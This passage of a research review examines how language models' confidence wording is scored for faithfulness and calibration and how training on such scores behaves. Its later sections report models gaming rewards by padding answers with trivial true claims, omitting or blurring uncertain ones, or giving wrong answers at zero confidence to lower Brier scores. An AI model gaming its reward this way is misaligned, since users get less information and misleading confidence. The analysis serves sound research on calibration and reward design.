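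*MetaFaith* kept the conditional score but measured both quantities differently. Scores from its new decisiveness prompt correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of hedges, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 prompt. For internal confidence, the judge decides whether each of 20 further responses supports the claim, and a response that doesn't address it counts as half. In the earlier example, where four of the ten further biographies gave Ghent, one gave Bruges and five were silent, the confidence would be 0.65. The responses no longer have to contain the same claims in the same order, so the measure can handle longer answers.

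The study covered 16 models and ten sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science. Without a request to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts for each question set, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The researchers then told the models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty and gave them examples of hedges, which raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no prompt.

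GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 on PopQA with this prompt, up from 0.57 with a simple request to hedge. A version that gave examples of hedges but didn't mention self-awareness scored 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the improvement did not depend on telling the model that it could sense its uncertainty.

### Why can constant hedging score 0.75?

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording ignores its confidence. That is the right figure for a model that always sounds certain, but other uninformative strategies do better. If every claim has the same decisiveness $d$ and internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the conditional score is:

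$$1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

For $d=1$ this gives 0.5. Writing "probably" before every claim, read as 0.75, gives 0.69, which is higher than the average of any of the 16 models with the simple prompts. Making every claim sound 50% sure gives 0.75, as good as GPT-4o-mini's best result. As with ECE, a model's score may improve only because it hedges more.

Measuring the correlation between decisiveness and confidence would reveal constant hedging, because a model that always hedges to the same degree would show no correlation. In *MetaFaith*'s tests with no prompt or a simple one, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was clearly positive for only two of the 16 models.

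Very low scores have a different problem. If all ten bins contain responses, the score can't fall below 0.20, even for a model that sounds certain whenever its confidence is low and dismissive whenever it is high. *MetaFaith* reports 0.00 for Gemini 2.0 Flash on one question set and 0.13 for another model on a knowledge test, probably because some bins were empty. Empty bins may also explain part of the finding that some methods for improving calibration against truth harm faithfulness, since one of those methods scored only 0.10 to 0.17.

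*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* puts the same number of responses in each bin, so that none is empty, and weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the earlier scores.

### Can a model learn to hedge faithfully?

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to express their uncertainty faithfully. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often each answer conflicted with the other nine. They used a table to convert the resulting confidence into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", and another language model to work the hedge into the answer. The three models learned to write these hedged answers directly. None of these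 steps used the correct answers to the questions.

On other PopQA questions, the conditional score rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, scored 0.78 on PopQA and almost as high on two question sets not used in training. This is only slightly above the 0.75 for constant hedging, but the model's hedges covered the whole scale. Choosing decisiveness at random from that scale would score about 0.67, so the hedges carried some information about how the model's answers varied.

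On PopQA, 34% of OLMo2 13B's answers used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". One sampled answer was that it is "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed the film *Two of Us*. Such an answer may be faithful if the model spreads its guesses over many names and gives each a low probability, but it would puzzle a reader because it reads as a firm denial. "I don't know" would be clearer.

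Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points across the three question sets. However, Eikema and colleagues counted any answer that contained the correct name as right, so a sentence saying that the correct director could not be the answer would count. They also say that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

### Do models use the same hedge for the same confidence?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. If its answers agreed 90% of the time whenever it wrote "perhaps", a program could convert the word to 0.9. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences that contained it, then used this average to predict the internal confidence of new sentences with the same hedge.

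The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from another set. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a translation table for its hedges would need to be specific to the subject.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable. For most models, the correlation between the rankings on two question sets was at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a hedge, and removing that category changed the result for most models.

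| Model | Error, same question set | Error, other question sets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

These models distinguished hedging from not hedging much more reliably than they distinguished one hedge from another. The average confidences of different hedges were also similar. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of these averages within a question set was only about 8% of their mean. This makes its small prediction errors, 0.08 and 0.12, less impressive, because if all hedges correspond to nearly the same confidence, using the wrong one adds little error.

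### Which internal confidence should the words match?

A faithfulness score also depends on how the evaluator estimates internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compared three estimates for the same written reasoning. One used the model's internal activations and token probabilities, another used token probabilities alone, and the third had the model continue from the same point ten times and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step.

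The choice of estimate changed which model looked more faithful. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored higher than the larger QwQ-32B with the first two estimates (0.77 against 0.73, and 0.78 against 0.76) but lower with the third (0.66 against 0.67). Across models and tasks, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with token probabilities and 0.10 with repeated continuations. Researchers who report that a model's words match its internal confidence therefore have to say which estimate they used.

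### Can faithfulness replace calibration?

Measuring faithfulness avoids the need for fallible verifiers, and Yona and colleagues (2024) give two further arguments for it. First, a model that cannot distinguish its true claims from its false ones could be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which helps nobody. Second, they imagine a model trained on conspiracy theories that has high confidence in a false claim. Hedging the claim heavily for the sake of calibration would misrepresent that confidence.

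The first argument is sound, but it supports measuring discrimination as well as calibration. The second holds if "I am sure" only describes the speaker, but the hedge would be more useful to a reader deciding whether to believe the claim.

An invented example shows how the two aims differ. A model makes 50 claims about famous people, of which 45 are true, and 50 about obscure people, of which 15 are true. It repeats every claim in all 20 further answers, so its internal confidence is always 1. The rows of the table differ only in wording.

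| Wording | Faithfulness | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" for every claim | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "60% sure" for every claim | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| "90% sure" for famous people, "30% sure" for obscure ones | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The first text is perfectly faithful, even though 40 of its firm statements are false. The third is calibrated, and the reader can see which claims to check, but it is no more faithful than the uninformative second text. Ranking the texts by faithfulness would put the first one at the top, although it is the worst for the reader.

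Real models make such repeated errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if all 15 further answers had the same meaning as the original wrong one. They tested semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, on trivia and science questions. Its AUROC for separating correct answers from errors that varied was 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around chance. Part of this drop follows from the definition, which selects errors without variation. Even so, a model with faithful wording, which hedged only when its answers varied, would state all of these errors firmly.

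Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers to the same question, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If that trend holds, faithful hedges will flag a smaller share of errors as models grow. A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, since Llama 3.1 70B made the same ones on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made them. But a hedge based on another model's answers does not reflect the writer's own confidence.

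Faithfulness scores can also stay almost constant when accuracy falls sharply. The DeepSeek model in the comparison of estimates solved 63% of competition mathematics problems but only 6% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. When confidence was estimated from repeated continuations, the model's faithfulness was 0.66 on the mathematics problems and 0.65 on the exam. The average decisiveness of its reasoning on the exam was still 0.68.

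Faithfulness could stand in for calibration if internal confidence were calibrated. A faithfulness of 0.9 would then mean that changing the stated probabilities by 0.1 on average could make them perfectly calibrated. But checking that internal confidence is calibrated requires verdicts on whether claims are true, at least for a sample of similar claims. When Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to be faithful in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, they add separate rewards for correct answers and for calibration against truth.

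### What does a low score establish?

A low faithfulness score shows that the wording does not reflect how the model's answers vary, provided that the judge read the hedges correctly and the estimate of internal confidence is sound. It doesn't show whether the model sounded too sure or too unsure. In the study of reasoning models, a Llama model's decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after training on long written reasoning, while its confidence from token probabilities rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Its faithfulness dropped because it sounded too unsure. The average of decisiveness minus confidence, with its sign, would show the direction of the mismatch.

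An evaluator can sometimes show that a model is overconfident without knowing which answers are true, because contradictory answers can't all be right. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions 20 times each, and the model gives every answer a probability of 0.95. If the most common answer to each question appears 12 times on average, and the others contradict it and each other, at most 60% of the 2,000 answers can be true. The model is then overconfident by at least 35 percentage points on average, and by more if some of the most common answers are wrong.

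Excessive hedging can't be detected without knowing which claims are true, because a model that gives the same answer 20 times and calls it "possible" each time could be right or wrong.

The 60% limit applies to all the answers together, not to the one text a reader sees. If that text contains the most common answer to every question, all of its claims could be true. The historian reads that Ada Brandt was born in Ghent, while the model answered "Bruges" just as firmly in eight of 20 attempts. Those eight answers don't prove the text wrong, but they give her a good reason to check the birth record before she books the trip.

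## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

Developers can use a claim-level score to train a model as well as to test it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For a calibration reward, the program gets a verdict on each claim, compares it with the stated probability, and averages or adds up the results. In *preference training*, the program supplies pairs of responses, and training makes the better response in each pair more likely. With either method, the model may learn to raise its score by changing what it writes instead of by judging its claims more accurately.

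### Why doesn't a proper score prevent this?

For any given claim, a writer minimizes the expected Brier score by stating an honest probability, but can lower it further by making a safer claim instead. An honestly stated claim with a chance $q$ of being true has an expected score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a chance of 50% and about 0.01 for 99%.

Suppose a biographer has ten specific claims about Ada Brandt. Four have a 90% chance of being true, four have 70% and two have 50%. The table compares an honest text with four altered versions of it. In every row, the stated probabilities are right on average.

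| What the writer does | Claims | Expected Brier score | Specific true claims expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| States all ten with honest probabilities | 10 | 0.170 | 7.4 |
| Adds ten trivial claims, each 99% likely | 20 | 0.090 | 7.4 |
| Leaves out the six less certain claims | 4 | 0.090 | 3.6 |
| Makes those six vague enough to be 98% likely | 10 | 0.048 | 3.6 |
| Gives all ten claims the average, 74% | 10 | 0.192 | 7.4 |

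Padding and omission both nearly halve the Brier score. Vagueness, such as writing "Belgium" instead of "Ghent", lowers it even more. Band and colleagues suspected this kind of shift when an earlier version of their model began making less precise claims. Stating the average accuracy as the probability of every claim makes the Brier score worse, but over many texts ECE would be 0 in all five rows. A model that estimates each claim's probability badly could therefore lower its ECE by always stating the average.

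The expected Brier score is also close to 0, the best possible score, when a writer gives a probability near 0 to a claim that is almost certainly false. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small Qwen model to answer questions and state its confidence. The model solved 95.4% of the easy problems in a mathematics set when they rewarded only correct answers, but 0.03% when they rewarded only the Brier score. Models trained with rewards of this kind sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

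For single answers, there is a simple remedy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. With honest confidence, the expected reward is:

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

This grows with $q$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, this reward led to an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a reward based on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

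When Tan and colleagues gave the Brier score twice the weight of the correctness term, the expected reward became $q(2q-1)$, which is negative for any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores better, because it earns 0. On questions with some of the evidence removed, accuracy was 9.6% on the hard ones and 53.0% on the easy ones, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% when training rewarded correctness alone.

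The remedy does not carry over to long texts, because it assumes one answer to one question. If the program adds up the reward over all claims, each trivial claim with a 99% chance of being true adds 0.98 to the total. If the program averages the reward, the model can also raise its reward by leaving out difficult claims.

### Do trained models really pad and omit?

The clearest evidence comes from training for factuality, where the reward depends on the share of claims a verifier supports, not on stated confidence. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several such rewards. They averaged results over six prompt sets and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained model's response was better than the original model's.

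| What the reward includes | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per response | Judged better than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and quality of the answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The second reward produced the most accurate and detailed responses by claim count, but the judge rated them lowest. The model had learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes, a model gave his profession and then many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a term for answer quality to the reward largely fixed this.

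Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this method, using about a tenth of the original training. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. However, these claims also appeared in up to 46% of biographies from other methods that produced long answers, so the experiment shows that padding raises the reward but not that the reward caused the padding.

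They also saw an extreme case of omission. One method, whose reward suits short questions with a known answer, reduced the average biography from 27.6 claims to 0.6. The model trained with it had the highest share of supported claims of all the models, 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained one.

### LoVeC: a number after each sentence

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. In one example, a model wrongly states that doctors treat a rare neurological disease with antibiotics, but it gives the sentence a 2, so the false claim stays in the text with a warning to the reader.

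During training, a fact-checking model rates each sentence from 0 to 10 for accuracy, so a sentence can be partly right. If $c_i$ is the stated number and $f_i$ the rating, both divided by 10, the main part of the reward for $n$ sentences is:

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{f_i\ln c_i+(1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

This reward is log loss with its sign reversed. The constants $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. A cap on the probabilities keeps the penalty finite when the model gives a false sentence a confidence of 10. In tests on fixed text, the calibration error was 0.025 with this reward, compared with 0.087 for a squared penalty like the Brier score and 0.108 for the plain distance between confidence and rating.

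The published code adds a small bonus for accuracy, but a model could still gain by writing deliberate falsehoods. An obviously false sentence marked 0 earns 31.6 points, while a sentence that is equally likely to be true or false earns an average of 27.7 when marked 5. The models did not exploit this, as average accuracy was 0.72 before reinforcement learning and 0.73 after, and the texts stayed about the same length. Zhang and colleagues also checked the variety of sentences and vocabulary for signs of manipulation, but none of these checks would show whether the sentences had become vaguer or more trivial.

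In the first of two tests, each model wrote its own text and numbers. In the second, the text was fixed and the model only added the numbers, one sentence at a time. The table gives the results for biographies, which the models were not trained on. ECE-M is the version of ECE for graded answers, and the rank correlation measures how well the numbers order the sentences by accuracy. LUQ estimates confidence from repeated texts.

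| Method | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama model | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, fixed text | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC, its own text | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.69 |

With a fixed text, all models judge the same sentences with the same accuracy ratings. None can gain by padding, omitting or being vague, so any difference in score comes from the numbers they assign. The two LoVeC rows are not comparable because the higher ECE-M for the model's own text could mean that its numbers were worse or that its sentences were harder to judge. A test on fixed text measures how well a model judges sentences it is given, but not which sentences it would write.

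On fixed text, LoVeC's advantage over LUQ was almost entirely in calibration. LoVeC ranked the sentences only slightly better, so recalibrating LUQ on separate data might have closed much of the gap. But LoVeC takes much less compute to run because it writes the numbers along with the text. In a test with Gemma 2, it was 20 times as fast.

These Brier scores are not comparable with scores for true-or-false claims. A sentence with an accuracy rating of 7 and a confidence of 7 adds nothing to LoVeC's Brier score, but a true-or-false claim with a 70% chance of being true adds 0.21 on average, even if the writer states exactly 70%.

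### CURE: why did joint training produce high confidence everywhere?

CURE, the method of Liu and Wang, has the model reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a probability. They first tried to train accuracy and calibration together. If $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, $p_k$ is the stated probability and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim, the joint reward was:

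$$\sum_k \bigl(z_k + 1-(z_k-p_k)^2-\epsilon\bigr)$$

About 95% of the model's stated probabilities ended up above 0.9. One reason is that the model's claims became more accurate during training, so high confidence was usually right. The other is that reinforcement learning compares whole responses that contain different claims, and the number of true claims affects the reward far more than the quality of the probabilities does.

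For example, suppose 84% of a model's claims are true and it assigns each one a probability of 0.95. Replacing one false claim with a true one adds 1.9 to the reward, while lowering the probability of a claim from 0.95 to the correct average of 0.84 adds only 0.012. With 20 claims, correcting all the probabilities adds 0.24, which is easily masked by reward differences due to content.

Liu and Wang therefore split the training into stages.

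1. **Format.** The model learns to write relevant, checkable claims that match its reasoning.
2. **Calibration.** The program takes a list of claims and has another model correct the probabilities, raising them for supported claims and lowering them for unsupported ones. Preference training then favors the corrected version. Both versions contain the same claims, so the model can't gain by choosing easier ones.
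3. **Accuracy.** Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. It doesn't apply the reward to the words and numbers that express confidence, in order to preserve what the model learned in the second stage.

The second stage restores the fixed set of claims that a proper score requires, but it does not use a proper score. The corrections push probabilities above 0.8 for supported claims and close to 0 for unsupported ones. If the model is right about a certain kind of claim 70% of the time, no corrected example will give such a claim a probability of 70%. This may be why the second stage improved discrimination but not calibration on FactBench, a set of prompts that often lead to errors. AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.648, while the Brier score worsened from 0.200 to 0.214.

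The case against joint training also depends on which measure is used. On the same prompts, the finished CURE model had a better AUROC than the best jointly trained version (0.667 against 0.621), about the same accuracy (84.4% against 83.9%) and a slightly worse Brier score (0.195 against 0.188).

### What do the biography results show about ECE?

On biographies, CURE made the Llama model's claims much more accurate, but its ECE got worse. The table's fifth column gives the Brier score for always stating the model's average accuracy as the confidence.

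| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.691 |
| After the format stage | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.250 | 0.618 |
| After the calibration stage | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.228 | 0.688 |
| Finished | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.676 |

Someone who looked only at ECE would choose the original model, even though more than half of its claims were false. The finished model makes about 20 more true claims per hundred, a large improvement that ECE does not measure.

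The Brier score and AUROC also got worse, however, so the higher ECE should not be dismissed as a quirk of the metric. Assigning every claim the finished model's average accuracy would have worked better than using the model's own probabilities. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration to uniformly low confidence, but its AUROC of 0.691 shows that its confidence varied with whether its claims were true. On this evidence, the training improved the model's claims but not the confidence it attached to them.

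The comparison also mixes two sources of confidence. The original model did not write any probabilities, so Liu and Wang calculated its confidence from its token probabilities, which readers of its prose would not see. If all its claims count as stated with certainty, its ECE equals its error rate, 0.543, and the finished model's ECE of 0.189 is a clear improvement for readers.

### Which safeguards help?

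**A penalty per claim.** In its last stage, CURE gives each claim a reward of $z_k-\epsilon$, where the penalty $\epsilon$ is 0.6. A claim with a chance $q$ of being true earns $q-0.6$ on average, so leaving out claims that are less than 60% likely to be true raises the expected total reward. This discourages guessing but not padding, because a trivial claim at 99% earns 0.39 and a difficult one at 70% earns only 0.10. CURE relies on a separate relevance check to keep out trivial claims. The same penalty had even less effect in the earlier joint reward, because a false claim with a stated probability of 0 still earned 0.4.

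To detect omissions, an evaluator can start with a list of facts that a good answer should contain and measure recall by counting how many the text includes. Liu and Wang did this with FactRBench, which has such a list for each question. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall, while at 1.0 the model became overcautious and recall fell.

Researchers without a reference list often estimate recall by dividing the number of supported claims by a typical number for that kind of prompt, and capping the result at 1. This rewards responses for making more supported claims, whatever the claims are about. The typical number also depends on which models the researchers use to calculate it. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could move a combined score for precision and this kind of recall by more than 0.1, even when the responses being scored were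 identical.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, show how much accuracy a model can gain by making its claims less specific. They ask a model the same question 100 times and start with its most common answer. They then add similar answers to form increasingly large groups, and have GPT-4o write a vaguer claim to cover each group. They use questions with known answers to find how vague the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy.

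For example, the model wrongly gave Kyiv as the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman. Changing "Kyiv" to "a major cultural center in central or eastern Ukraine" left the claim wrong, but changing it to "a major cultural center of Ukraine" made it right. With such rewrites, a small Llama model scored higher than GPT-4o on a hard set of factual questions, although it had learned nothing new. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite claims directly, and its rewrites raised the factuality scores of biographies.

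They measured how much less informative the vaguer claims were by estimating the probability of each claim given only the question. A claim's informativeness is minus the logarithm of that probability, and it fell steadily as accuracy rose. Suppose Brandt could have been born in any of 100 equally likely cities, 20 of them in Belgium. Naming Ghent has an informativeness of 4.6, naming Belgium 1.6, and saying that she was born somewhere 0.

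This measure doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so a training reward should count it only for true claims. If the answer "Ghent" has a 50% chance of being right and "Belgium" has a 98% chance, their expected rewards are 2.3 and 1.6, so the writer does better on average by naming the city.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses the same idea to replace uncertain claims with more general ones, and measures how much information remains. Across five models and two sets of long answers, replacing claims balanced errors and retained information better than deleting them.

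The final test needs a different verifier from the one used in training, because a model can learn the training verifier's mistakes. For example, if the verifier rejects true claims that it can't find online, training will teach the model to avoid obscure facts or state them with low confidence. The same verifier would then score this change as an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues used the original Llama model as the fact-checker during reinforcement learning and GPT-4o for the final test, so the improvement does not depend on a single checker. The preference-trained version of LoVeC used GPT-4o for both. When Llama supplied the training labels instead, ECE-M on fixed text rose from 0.050 to 0.098. GPT-4o's labels may have been better, but some of the difference could come from using the same model for training and testing.

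Chen and colleagues also changed the verifier's language models between training and testing, but kept VeriScore's overall method and its use of Google search. The two verifiers therefore probably share some errors. Checking a sample by hand would reveal these errors, but Chen and colleagues skipped this because of the cost.

### Does a fixed format solve the matching problem?

When a model writes a number next to each claim, the evaluator has no hedges to match or convert. Some ambiguity remains in LoVeC, because each number applies to a sentence, which can contain several claims. A 7 could mean that the whole sentence is probably right or that about 70% of its details are. The model is told to rate how certain it is that the sentence is correct, but the rating used in training measures how much of the sentence is correct.

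A fixed format avoids the problem of scoring ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues left methods that express doubt in words out of their comparison because such wording is hard to score automatically. Liu and Wang score a list of claims, but the user sees an answer written in a later step, when the model turns the more confident claims into prose and adds the numbers. If that step dropped a number, merged two claims or made one sound firmer, the list's score would not change.

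A test of the confidence numbers covers much of what users read, as long as users can see those numbers. If the developer hides them, the sentence about antibiotics becomes a plain false assertion, no matter how low the confidence attached to it was.
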